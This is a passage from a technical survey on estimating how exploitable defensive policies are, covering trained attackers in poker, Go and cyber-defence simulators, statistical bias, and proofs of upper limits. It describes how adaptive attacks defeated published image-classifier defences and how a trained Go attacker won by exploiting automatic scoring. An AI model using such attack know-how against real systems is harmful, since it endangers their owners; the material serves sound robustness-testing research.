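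The program also has to hold the full list of possible hidden states in memory, which is a more serious restriction for cyber defence. This is easy with two hidden cards, but a network of dozens of machines, each of which may or may not have raised an alert, has far too many combinations. Timbers and colleagues suggest that a learned model of the hidden information could replace the list, but they did not test this.

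### How much of the exact value it recovers

The method's accuracy can be measured in games where the exact exploitability is known. In the final version, from 2022, the trained attacker recovered 98% of the exact value against a random player in Leduc poker. In seven other small games, it recovered between 95% and 99.9% against players produced by ten rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. These players are harder targets because, unlike the simplest test policies, they respond to the state of the game.

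Limit hold'em allows a comparison between the methods. The figures below are thousandths of a big blind per game, summed over both seats.

| Defender | Exact best response | Local best response | Learned, 2020 | Learned, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,310 | 1,610 | 2,270 |
| Plays at random | 8,800 | 5,690 | 8,710 | 7,960 |

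Local best response recovers 99% against the player who always calls, because it assumes exactly that behavior. Against random play it recovers only 65%, while the 2022 learned attacker recovers 90%.

The two learned columns cover the same defenders in different years, but the estimate for "always calls" rose from 69% of the exact value to 97%, while the estimate for random play fell from 99% to 90%. In Leduc poker, the 2020 attacker had recovered 86% of the exact value against random play and 93% against a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A simpler version that stored a separate estimate for every position, without a neural network, had recovered 99.6% against random play. So even in games this simple, the implementation can change the estimate by ten or twenty percentage points. Both estimates are lower bounds, so the higher one for each defender is closer to the true value, but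 without the exact values nobody could have known how far below it the estimate was.

Timbers and colleagues say that these comparisons were particularly helpful in developing the algorithm. Before trusting the training code on a large network, a tester could make the same kind of comparison on a version small enough to solve exactly.

The 2022 experiments took a lot of compute, with each run using roughly 128 of Google's specialised processors to play games and four more to train the network.

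### Attacking AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against two Go agents built to AlphaZero's design. One agent learned to judge positions from the final results of games, and the other from its own estimates 25 moves later. The second agent won about three-quarters of its games against the first. But the attackers won roughly 40% of their games against this stronger agent and 20% against the weaker one.

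If both sides played perfectly, they would win equally often, averaged over both colours. An attacker that wins 40% of its games has therefore not shown that the agent is exploitable.

The researchers then changed the training schedule. AlphaZero-style agents simulate possible continuations before each move, and play worse with fewer simulations. The attacker first trained against an agent limited to one simulation per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800, keeping what it had learned at each stage. It then won around 90% of its games against the agent using all 800 simulations. The defenders had not changed, so a tester who had stopped after the original runs would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both.

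A large gain also needs inspection. In the 2020 experiments, the attacker beat a separately trained Go agent by exploiting the scoring. It kept playing until the board was almost full, and the agent then passed, predicting a win. The automatic scoring counted stones that human players would have removed as dead, so the attacker won a game it would have lost under human conventions. A network simulator may have similar quirks, so somebody has to check how a trained attacker wins before attributing its gain to a weakness in the policy.

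### Gain against training effort

Timbers and colleagues also propose using a trained attacker to measure how hard a policy is to exploit. A chess program that loses to one ingenious line of play and a program that resigns on its first move are equally exploitable, since an attacker can beat either one every game. But the attacker needs more training to learn to beat the first program.

Two policies in Leduc poker have almost equal exploitability, but an attacker must train longer to exploit one than the other. The easier one to exploit always folds and has an exact exploitability of 1. The harder one comes from seven rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm and has an exploitability of 1.01. An attacker that trains for long enough gains about the same from both.

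The two-server game can show a more extreme difference. Suppose the defender inspects A with the optimal probability of 3/4 until the attacker has made one particular sequence of ten raids, and with probability 0.6 after that. An attacker who knows the sequence can make those raids and then gain 1.2 a night. Over a long enough period, this policy is as exploitable as one that uses 0.6 from the start. But an attacker who raids at random needs at least 1,024 nights on average to hit the sequence. Until then, each raid earns 0.75 on average, so the attacker can't tell from its results whether it is getting closer.

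In the 2020 chess experiments, the attacker learned to beat an agent that had trained for 50,000 batches of games, but failed against versions trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against them by chance, so it had nothing to learn from. We cannot tell from its failure whether the later versions had an exploitable weakness.

The natural way to report these results is a curve of the attacker's gain against training compute, which fits the earlier definition of bounded exploitability for a named attack method. At any budget, the attacker's gain minus the game value is a lower bound on the bounded exploitability. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, an attacker with more compute would probably gain more. A flat curve is harder to interpret, since the attacker may have found the best response or may be stuck on a worse one, as in the ten-raid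 example.

The ranking of two policies can depend on how strong an attacker the tester uses. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested agents for the board game Diplomacy against attackers built from only a few samples and against the best attackers found. Agents from two of the new training methods looked clearly less exploitable than an agent that imitated human play when the attackers used few samples, but the difference was less clear against the best attackers. An owner who expects only casual intruders might still choose a policy based on the few-sample results, but someone else may later publish a better attack.

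The compute axis should include all the compute the testers used, including failed runs and tuning. Timbers and colleagues report that the number of simulations per move had a massive effect in their card and dice games, which they discovered by running many variants. A curve that counts only the final successful run understates the compute it took to find the attack.

### Attackers for simulated networks

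Network-defence researchers mostly use standard reinforcement learning to train the attacker. *PoolFlip* (2025) names two common choices: PPO, which adjusts the attacker's action probabilities in small steps, and DQN, which learns a value for each action. With either method, the attacker learns from its permitted observations and rewards over many episodes in the simulator, without needing to query the defender in imagined situations. The approach goes back to at least 2019, when *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* used it to find attacks on policies that decide which intrusion alerts to investigate. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) used it for defences that keep changing a system's configuration. Both papers trained the attacker as one step in a larger procedure that trains both sides repeatedly.

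The CAGE competitions used scripted attackers by choice. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) notes that the CybORG simulator lets researchers build others, and that one team had already trained a better attacker than DQN by splitting the task into levels. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) trained attackers against two existing defenders, KEEP and CardiffUni. On networks where the attacker had extra actions, every trained attacker caused the defenders significantly greater losses than the B-line and Meander scripts. The attackers rewarded for progress towards their target reached it more often than one trained without such a reward.

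The choice of reward can bias the estimate. If testers want the worst case for the defender, the attacker's final score has to be the defender's loss. But that loss may come long after the move that caused it, which slows learning. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025), in *CyGym*, a network simulator modelled partly on a real hacking campaign against American infrastructure, add a bonus at each step equal to

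β(γφₜ − φₜ₋₁),

where φₜ is the share of machines compromised at time t, γ is the discount on future rewards and β is a small weight. Over a long run, the discounted bonuses cancel out except for a term that depends only on the starting state. They speed up learning without changing which attack is best, and the published payoffs leave them out.

An attacker trained against one defender gives a poor estimate of another defender's exploitability. In the CyGym experiments, the main attacker gained 1,328 against the learned defender it trained on, while an attacker choosing moves at random gained 1,085. Against a simple routine that scans every seven days and resets everything every 30, the trained attacker gained only 840 and the random one 1,044. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning lowered the scores of all the defenders it faced. Such an attacker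 is a harder test than a scripted one, but it cannot be expected to be a best response to every defender.

The estimate also depends on the learning algorithm. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) cites results from CyberBattleSim, another simulator, in which a basic Q-learning attacker earned about 270 points and a deep Q-learning attacker up to 430. Testers can train several kinds of attacker and keep the best result, since each gives a valid lower bound on exploitability. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses a similar idea during training for games with continuous actions. It keeps several candidate responses and scores the current strategy against the best of them. Testers should measure the highest-scoring attacker again on fresh episodes, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably too high.

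Training attackers to estimate the exploitability of a single policy need not take much compute. Lanier and colleagues find that procedures that solve the whole game use most of their compute to measure every pairing of attacker and defender. Ten attackers and ten defenders make 100 pairings, but a tester with one finished defender needs to measure only its pairings with the ten attackers.

### When an action can involve many machines

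Standard methods work well when the program can list all its actions. In a modified version of CAGE 2, *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) counts 178 defender actions with 16 machines and 673 with 61, an increase of 11 per machine, which a neural network can handle. But in CyGym, a single action by either player can target any set of machines, so 61 machines would allow 2⁶¹ sets, or about 2 × 10¹⁸, before counting the choice of exploit.

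Many algorithms handle large action sets by having one network output an action as a list of numbers, which the program then rounds to actual choices. Lanier and Vorobeychik argue that this rarely finds good combinations because the program rounds each part separately. They instead use a second network, the critic, which estimates the long-run value of any complete action. For each machine, the program lists every move that targets it alone, scores these moves with the critic, keeps the best few and picks one at random, favoring higher scores. It then merges the picks into one joint action. The number of moves to score grows in proportion to the number of machines, which keeps the search manageable.

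Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that this can miss attacks whose parts are worth little separately. For example, if two servers back each other up, disabling one achieves nothing because the other takes over, but disabling both at once stops the service. A search that scores each server separately finds no benefit in disabling either. Their game-solving procedure can tolerate this because it needs only a better response than the current one at each round. The omission matters more to a tester looking for the worst case, because coordinated attacks of this kind may do the most damage.

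For larger networks, Lanier and Vorobeychik's later system, MetaDOAR, learns to pick a few promising machines at each step and considers actions only on those. The number it picks grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so with the published settings it picks four machines out of 10,000. In tests with two random seeds, it had higher average payoffs than the other methods tested at every network size from ten machines to 10,000. These averages cover both players, so they do not show how much stronger the attacker became.

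Lanier and Vorobeychik also prove a limit on how much value this shortcut can lose. If leaving out the other machines never loses more than Δ in value at any one step, the total loss is at most Δ/(1 − γ). With their γ of 0.99, that is 100Δ, so the shortcut could miss a large attack even if it loses little at each step. The proof assumes that the program has the exact value of every action, and computing Δ would mean evaluating all the actions that the shortcut skips.

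## How far can a trained attacker fall short of the worst case?

Suppose a tester examines the two-server policy that inspects A with probability 0.6, but tries only raids on B. The attacker gains 0.6 a night, so the tester reports an exploitability of 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. The true figure is 0.45. Exploitability is never negative, so a negative result shows that the search missed the attacker's best option.

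Most failed searches are harder to spot. An attacker that raids A one night in three gains 0.8, so the estimate is 0.05, the same figure that a nearly optimal policy would produce.

### A low estimate has two explanations

Apart from sampling error, an estimate of this kind can be too low but never too high. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, explain why this is true of local best response, the poker method described earlier. The attacking program plays by the rules, so on average it cannot win more than the worst-case opponent would. The same argument applies whether the attack comes from a neural network, a script or a lucky guess, provided that it doesn't exploit an error in the simulator.

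A low estimate may therefore mean that the policy is strong or that the search was weak. Poker researchers could not tell which was true of DeepStack, a program that played 33 professionals at no-limit hold'em in 2016 and won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response, tried with four sets of permitted actions, lost between 383 and 775 thousandths per hand to it. *DeepStack* (2017) offers both explanations: either finding the program's weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search, or the program is much less exploitable than its rivals. The paper lists the lower bound on exploitability as 0, which is reasonable because an attacker who swaps seats could break even by copying the program.

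Even the result closest to zero was −383 ± 219. Its whole 95% confidence interval was negative, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

A tester of a network defender will rarely get such a clear warning, because nobody knows the game value. The tester can still compare how much different attackers gain against the same policy. If a random attacker gains more than the trained one, the trained attacker is not a best response.

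### Where the shortfall comes from

Write G for the average gain of a true best response. Let C be the most that any attacker could gain with the actions and information that the tester allows, T the true average gain of the attacker that training produced, and M the average that the tester measured. Then

G − M = (G − C) + (C − T) + (T − M).

The gap G − C comes from attacks that the attacker class cannot express, and C − T comes from training that stopped early or got stuck. Neither gap can be negative, but the sampling error, T − M, can be positive or negative.

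Lisý and Bowling's results for one fixed poker program, Full Cards, show the size of each. The program takes full account of the cards, but its strategy covers only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. It treats any other bet by an opponent as the most similar bet its strategy covers.

| Attacker | Gain per hand, in thousandths of a big blind |
|---|---|
| Local best response with the same four actions | −536 ± 87 |
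| Exact best response with the same four actions | 90 |
| Local best response with 56 bet sizes | 2,403 ± 87 |

With four actions, the local search won 626 less than the best it could have done. Even a perfect search with those actions would have won only 90, at least 2,313 less than an attacker with more bet sizes can win. The sampling error of 87 was small compared with either gap.

#### Attacks outside the attacker class

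The simplest case is a program that always calls. With 200 big blinds at stake, an opponent playing against it should wait until all the cards are out, then bet everything on any hand that is more likely than not to win. The opponent will bet on half the hands and win three-quarters of those bets, so it gains an average of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. An attacker that can only fold or call gains exactly 0, however long it trains.

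Research on cyber defence often uses very narrow attacker classes. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security, includes some original experiments in MiniCAGE, a version of CAGE 2 with two attackers, the B-line and Meander scripts. No amount of testing against these scripts can reveal a weakness that neither reaches.

#### Training that stops early or gets stuck

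When Lisý and Bowling allowed bets, local best response won 34 big blinds per hand from the program that always calls, still well below 50. Local best response bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, although later cards may reduce that chance. Forcing it to wait until the last two betting rounds to bet raised its gain to 49. It could have waited without being forced to, but its search was too greedy to find that better attack.

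A learning attacker can also get stuck because nothing it tries ever works, as in the chess experiments mentioned earlier. When Timbers and colleagues repeated that training, three separate runs gave similar results. This suggests the result was not a fluke, but all three runs could have been stuck for the same reason.

McFadden and colleagues find that the most common methodological problem in the papers they reviewed concerns policy convergence, or whether training has settled. It appears in 71.2% of the papers. Because the papers train both attackers and defenders, this figure isn't a failure rate for exploitability tests, but it suggests that testers should ask for evidence of convergence before believing a low estimate of exploitability.

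#### Sampling error

Suppose the tester does find the best attack on the policy with p = 0.6, which is to raid A every night. The attacker gains either 3 or 0 each night, with a standard deviation of about 1.47. Over 100 nights, the measured average will usually fall within 0.29 of the true average of 1.2. Narrowing that margin to 0.03 takes about 9,200 nights.

A measured average can be too high, so it is not quite a lower bound. The lower end of its confidence interval is safer to report. For example, the least exploitable competition program that Lisý and Bowling tested lost 3,302 ± 122, so they conclude with 97.5% confidence that every program they tested was exploitable for more than 3,180.

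Testers can also reduce the noise without playing more games. *DeepStack* estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts it. Over 3,000 hands, one professional won 515 ± 575 chips per hand, but after this adjustment the program was ahead by 70 ± 119 chips per hand.

 

### Choosing the best of many attackers

Testers usually train several attackers and report the one that gains most. If they use the same runs to choose that attacker and to measure its gain, the measured gain will be too high on average, because the chosen attacker tends to have been lucky in those runs.

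The optimal two-server policy shows how large this bias can be. Every attack on it gains 0.75 a night on average. Suppose 20 training runs all produce attackers that always raid A, and the tester measures each attacker over its own 100 nights. Each average has a standard error of about 0.13, and the highest of the 20 will typically be around 1.0. The tester then reports an exploitability of about 0.25, although the policy's true exploitability is zero.

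To correct this, the tester freezes the winning attacker and measures it again on runs with new random draws. Its earlier luck does not carry over, so the new average is unbiased. The tester must report that average whatever it is, because picking the best of several new measurements would bring the bias back. The same correction is needed when the tester picks the best point in a training run or the best settings.

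The bias matters most when the attackers have similar results. For Slumbot, *DeepStack* reports several results, the largest of which are 4,020 ± 115 and 3,763 ± 104. Luck probably accounts for little of a figure as large as 4,020. But comparing two defenders can mislead if one faced 5 candidate attackers and the other 50.

### When no attack succeeds

Sometimes a tester counts successes, such as the number of episodes in which the attacker disrupts the operational server, and finds none. If the true success rate is r, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

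r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

So a run of 1,000 failures is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

Small success rates add up when an attacker can keep trying. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.3% it is about 95%. To show that 1,000 attempts would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once, the tester would need about 300,000 trials without a success.

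Real attempts may not be independent, because an intruder can learn from each failure and an alarm may end the campaign after the first one. The attacker budget should therefore include the number of attempts the claim covers and what carries over from one attempt to the next.

The 3/n limit also applies only to the attacker used in the trials. The earlier policy, for example, stops defending after one particular sequence of ten raids. A random sequence of ten has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching it, so a tester who tries 300 random sequences has about a 75% chance of never finding it. The tester can then correctly report that random raiding succeeds less than about 1% of the time, even though an attacker who knows the sequence succeeds every time.

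### How image-classifier defences came to look strong

Researchers who defend image classifiers faced this problem some years ago. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The usual attack computes a gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the classifier's error, and repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that increases the error.

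In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on making the gradient useless, for example by adding a step with no usable slope or by changing the image at random. The standard attacks failed because they relied on the gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed. When computing the gradient, the researchers replaced the added step with a smooth approximation or averaged over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, leaving four with 0% accuracy.

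Researchers began adapting their attacks to the defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they examined.

Almost all of the 13 defences had been tested against some kind of adaptive attack, but the attack did not suit the defence. Some evaluations reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

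Training adapts a network attacker's choices to the policy it attacks, but not its list of available actions, its observations or its reward, which the tester picks beforehand.

### What evaluators do now

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) collected the common mistakes into a checklist. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the checklist's main advice as using adaptive and varied attacks and checking that they have converged. The same paper tests its own models with AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

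A standard package stops authors from choosing weak settings, but it is only a minimum test. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that results remain particularly sensitive to how testers configure and implement an attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that methods for comparing attacks are often flawed, and introduces a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of defences.

Practice is less settled where attacks are harder to express as an optimisation problem. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic tests of language model defences still used non-adaptive attacks, which it treats only as a baseline. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human attackers were often still more successful than automated ones.

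Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, study a case closer to that of a trained network attacker. They use reinforcement learning to tune an attack while it interacts with an image classifier that returns only its final decisions. The tuned attacks evaded Blacklight, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries. They argue that a defence is trustworthy only if it has faced an optimal adversary. That is the right standard, but a tester with only a lower bound cannot show that a defence meets it.

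### Checking the search

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should not occur if an attack is working properly. Most have a counterpart for network attackers.

| Warning sign for an image attack | Counterpart for a trained network attacker |
|---|---|
| Random search succeeds where the guided attack fails | Random moves gain more than the trained attacker |
| An attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with access | An attacker with less information gains more |
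| Allowing larger changes to the image does not help | Adding actions or compute does not help, or lowers the gain |
| Unlimited changes still do not always succeed | An attacker that starts with control of every machine still fails |

Local best response showed one of these signs against Slumbot: it won less when it was allowed to bet in the early rounds. These comparisons take little compute, but a search can pass them all and still miss the best attack.

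#### More algorithms, more seeds, better starting points

Running the same algorithm from several random seeds reduces the risk of missing an attack by chance. If each run has a 20% chance of finding an attack, ten independent runs will all miss it about 11% of the time. But the runs may all miss an attack for the same reason, as the three chess runs may have done, and then extra seeds help little. A different algorithm or a different set of actions is more likely to help.

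A warm start begins the search from an attacker that already works, such as the B-line script or one trained against a similar defender. If the tester keeps the original attacker as a candidate, the final estimate should be no worse than the best attack already known, apart from sampling error. For chess, Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the attacker's network on games that the target agent plays against itself. A warm-started search may stay close to its starting point, so some runs should still start from scratch.

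#### Planted weaknesses

A more direct check is to put a weakness into the defence on purpose and see whether the search finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test for image classifiers. The test retrains only the network's last layer, to separate images very close to the original from images at the edge of the permitted change. Every edge image is then an adversarial example by design, so a competent attack should find one.

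Of the original evaluations of 13 published defences, 11 failed the test. In one case, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time because a programming error let part of the network change during the attack. With the error fixed and more search steps allowed, the attack found the planted example every time, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60% to 1% or less.

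Another failed evaluation did not account for the defence's detector, which rejects suspicious images. For defences like this, Zimmermann and colleagues plant examples that the detector misses, then run a second test where the attack has to trigger the detector. An attack that doesn't account for the detector will do poorly on at least one of the two tests. Network attackers similarly need to reach their target without raising alerts.

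Passing the test does not prove that an attack is strong. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because the attack itself was sound and the flaw was in how it was used, and the other because the planted examples were so easy that random search found more than 75% of them. A test can also be so hard that even a good attack fails. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a very hard version, easing it until the attack succeeds, and then checking that random search does much worse.

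For a learned security policy, the tester could make a copy that stops responding to alerts from one server after a chosen series of events, and train a new attacker against it. The ten-raid sequence is a weakness of this kind, and longer sequences are harder to find. Random raiding finds a three-raid sequence once in eight tries, so planting one would be too easy a test. A 40-raid sequence is one of about a trillion possibilities, so almost no search would find it. Even if the search finds all of 20 planted weaknesses, it could still miss up to about 14% of weaknesses like them, by the zero-success formula. Real weaknesses may also be quite different from the ones a tester thinks of planting.

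### Why a plateau is not proof

The remaining check is to train the attacker for longer and see whether its gain still rises. If it does, the earlier estimate was too low. In their 2020 Go experiments, Timbers and colleagues found that the attacker took significantly longer to find an exploit when the defending program searched more before each move. A training budget that is enough for one policy may therefore be too small for a stronger one.

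When a trained attacker's gain stops rising, it may still be far below the worst case. An attacker using the same four actions as Full Cards would level off at 90 at best, and the curve would look the same whether or not other bets could win 2,403. The curve for the policy with the ten-raid sequence is also flat at first, and with a sequence of 20 raids it would stay flat for more than a million nights on average.

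Longer training, new seeds and planted weaknesses can each make an undiscovered attack less likely, but none of them puts an upper bound on what such an attack could gain. To know that the trained attacker's plateau is the worst case, the tester needs a separate proof that no attacker can gain more.

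## What can prove an upper limit on the attacker's gain?

An owner who can tolerate losing 2 a night needs a proof that no attack gains more than 2. In the two-server game, no raid yields more than 3, so 3 is already an upper limit. Against the policy that inspects A with probability 0.6, the weak tester who tried only raids on B gained 0.6 a night, so the worst case lies between 0.6 and 3. This range narrows if a tester finds an attack that gains more than 0.6 or proves a limit below 3.

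A limit that holds for every attack also holds for attackers with little compute, including any attack hard-coded into their programs. But proofs of such limits usually require pessimistic estimates somewhere, so the limit may be far above the true worst case.

### Giving the attacker more than it has

One way to get an upper limit is to replace the attacker's problem with an easier one and solve that exactly. Mathematicians call this a relaxation. In the two-server game, let the attacker see where the defender has gone before it raids. On 60% of nights the defender is at A, so the attacker raids B and gains 1. On the other 40% it raids A and gains 3. Its average is

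0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

The real attacker cannot do better than this, because the better-informed attacker could ignore its extra information and copy the real one. The worst case therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.8, a range that includes the true figure of 1.2. An owner who can tolerate a loss of 2 can accept the policy without knowing the exact figure, but one who can tolerate only 1.5 needs a tighter proof.

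To put an upper limit on exploitability as well, the tester needs a lower limit on the game value. An attacker who raids each server half the time gains at least 0.5 whatever the defender does, so the game value is at least 0.5 and the exploitability is at most 1.3.

A loose limit is a poor guide for choosing between policies. If the defender inspects A with probability p, this limit is p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, which is smallest when the defender always inspects A. That policy loses 1 a night in the worst case. The optimal policy loses only 0.75, but its proved limit is higher, at 1.5.

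The tightness of the limit depends on what the relaxation lets the attacker see. If the attacker sees all past inspections but not tonight's, it learns nothing useful, because the policy draws afresh each night. The limit is then 1.2, which is exactly the worst-case gain.

#### The defender's memory is part of the state

For a network, the natural relaxation lets the attacker see the true state s and the defender's memory m, but not the defender's next random choice. The backward calculation used for small games then becomes

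V(s, m) = maxₐ E[g + V(s′, m′)],

where g is the attacker's immediate gain and the average covers the defender's choice, the network's response and the new alert. If the real attacker does see all of this, as in Hammar's game, the answer is its exact best-response gain. Otherwise it is an upper limit.

If we leave out m and use the defender's average behaviour in each state, the result is no longer an upper limit on the attacker's gain. Suppose the defender inspects A and B on alternate nights, so it inspects each half the time. Against a defender who inspected each at random half the time, the best attack would gain 1.5 on average. But an attacker who knows the alternating pattern gains 1 one night and 3 the next, for an average of 2.

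Memory also makes the calculation large. CAGE 2 has 145 defender actions, so even with only ten possible alerts, each step can add any of 1,450 action-alert pairs to the memory, which gives about 4 × 10³¹ possible memories after ten steps. The exact method is practical only if the policy compresses its history into a modest number of memory states.

A tester can shrink the problem further by merging memory states, as long as the attacker may choose which of the merged states applies at each step. In the alternating example, the attacker would choose "tonight is a B night" every time and gain 3, so the limit is valid but no better than the obvious one.

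#### Checking a guess

The tester doesn't have to solve the relaxed problem exactly. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, prove a result about games in which only one player can act in each state. Fixing the defender's policy leaves the attacker as the only decision-maker, which is a special case. Write x for the state and memory together, and let W be any guess at the attacker's future gain, with W = 0 once the game is over. If

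W(x) ≥ E[g + W(x′)] for every x and every attacker action,

then W(x) is at least the attacker's true future gain from x. To see why, apply the inequality to W(x), then to W(x′), and so on until the game ends. The right-hand side becomes the attacker's total expected gain.

Suppose an intruder holds one machine. At each step it can act quietly, which gains 1 and carries a 20% chance of eviction, or noisily, which gains 2 and carries a 50% chance of eviction. A tester guesses that W = 6 is an upper limit on the intruder's expected total gain, then checks each action by adding its immediate gain to W times the chance of avoiding eviction. Acting quietly gives 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8 and acting noisily gives 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. Neither exceeds 6, so the intruder's expected total gain cannot exceed 6. The true maximum is 5. A guess of 4.5 fails because acting quietly gives 1 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 4.6, which is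 more than 4.5.

The guess can come from anywhere, including a trained neural network, but the inequality has to hold in every state. If it fails by at most ε in any state, the failures add at most Tε to the limit over a game of T steps. The tester still needs to know the largest failure over all states, which a random sample doesn't reveal. Anderson and colleagues show that when Q-learning is stopped after exploring a small part of a large game, the resulting policy can do much worse than its learned values indicate. They can still preserve a guarantee, but only against a known set of opponent policies.

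### Proving facts about the network itself

A policy network is a fixed mathematical function, so a program can sometimes prove facts about its outputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about one decision from proofs about a whole run.

To prove something about one decision, the tester specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. For example, the inputs might be all observations in which the operational server looks fully compromised, and the forbidden outputs might be every action except restoring it. One kind of verifier searches for an input that produces a forbidden output. Another calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit in the network can take, and checks whether the final range includes anything forbidden.

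These ranges are often too wide. If two units both equal an input x between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a calculation that treats them separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5, and more splits narrow it further. In the worst case, the number of splits needed grows exponentially. The problem is NP-hard for common networks, so nobody expects a method that is always fast.

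The networks in published tests are small. Marzari and colleagues compare verifiers on simple fully connected policies for tasks such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and avoiding aircraft collisions. On one collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find every input that leads to an unsafe action. An approximate method took 12.8 seconds but found only 90.8% of the unsafe region, and an attacker might well look for the rest.

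A proof about a single policy decision holds whatever the attacker does, as long as the observation falls in the set the proof covers. Limiting the attacker's gain also requires a model of the network. For example, suppose the policy provably restores a server after any alert on it, and an intruder there triggers an alert with probability at least 0.05 at each step, however it behaves. The intruder then lasts at most 20 steps on average before the restore. The weak point is the 0.05, which is an assumption about the monitoring system that the proof about the policy doesn't establish. The proof also doesn't limit how often the intruder comes back.

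Proofs about whole runs address this directly, but the computed set of reachable states becomes less precise as the run gets longer. Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmarks for such proofs, and they add that strategic opponents would fundamentally change what the proofs mean and how hard they are to obtain.

Policies with memory are harder still. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers forward from each step to the next, and the tester has to know which of these memories can occur. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) prove in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that calculating the exact share of possible memories that lead to an undesired action is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem. Their method instead estimates this share, with a stated error and confidence,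 and learns which memories are possible from the policy's own runs.

Such an estimate can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what an attacker can gain by steering the policy into a rare memory. For the policy with the ten-raid weakness, the estimated share of bad memories would be about 0.1%, but an attacker who knows the sequence can always reach one.

### Adding noise to obtain a certificate

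Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks because it treats the policy as a black box. The defender adds random noise to every observation before it reaches the policy. The noise limits how much a small change by the attacker can alter the distribution of the policy's inputs.

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, show how to calculate the limit for an attacker who can alter observations but not the true state. The attacker's budget τ limits the total size of its changes over a run, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The noise has standard deviation σ. The certificate can be applied to the question of whether a server survives a run.

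1. The tester runs the noisy policy many times without any altered observations. Suppose the server survives in 9,140 of 10,000 runs.
2. The tester allows for sampling error by subtracting √(ln(2/α)/2m), where m is the number of runs and 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence this is about 0.014, which leaves a survival probability of at least 0.90.
3. The tester calculates Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) − τ/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. No attacker within the budget can push the survival probability below this figure.
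4. If the result of a run is a score, the tester repeats the calculation for each score in the sample. Each gives a lower limit on the chance of scoring at least that much. Multiplying each chance by the gap from the next lower score, and adding up, gives a lower limit on the average. This requires scores that cannot be negative, so a tester who measures losses would first add a constant.

The third step assumes the worst case, in which all the noise values that lead to failure lie in the direction of the attacker's push. An attacker who shifts the average observation by τ then moves it τ/σ standard deviations towards failure.

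| Attacker's budget τ | Proved chance that the server survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| σ | 61% |
| 2σ | 24% |
| 3σ | 4% |

More noise makes τ/σ smaller, but it also makes the policy play worse. Wang and colleagues found that the certified score falls rapidly as the budget grows, and that even the noisy policy's certified score is well below the same policy's score without noise. Their training method widens the gap between the policy's estimates for its best and second-best actions, so a small change is less likely to reverse the choice. In one version of the pole-balancing task, this method doubled the certified score. They also ran tests on a driving simulator and three Atari games, using 10,000 runs for each certificate.

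An owner may care more about rare disasters than about the average. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a score that penalises variation:

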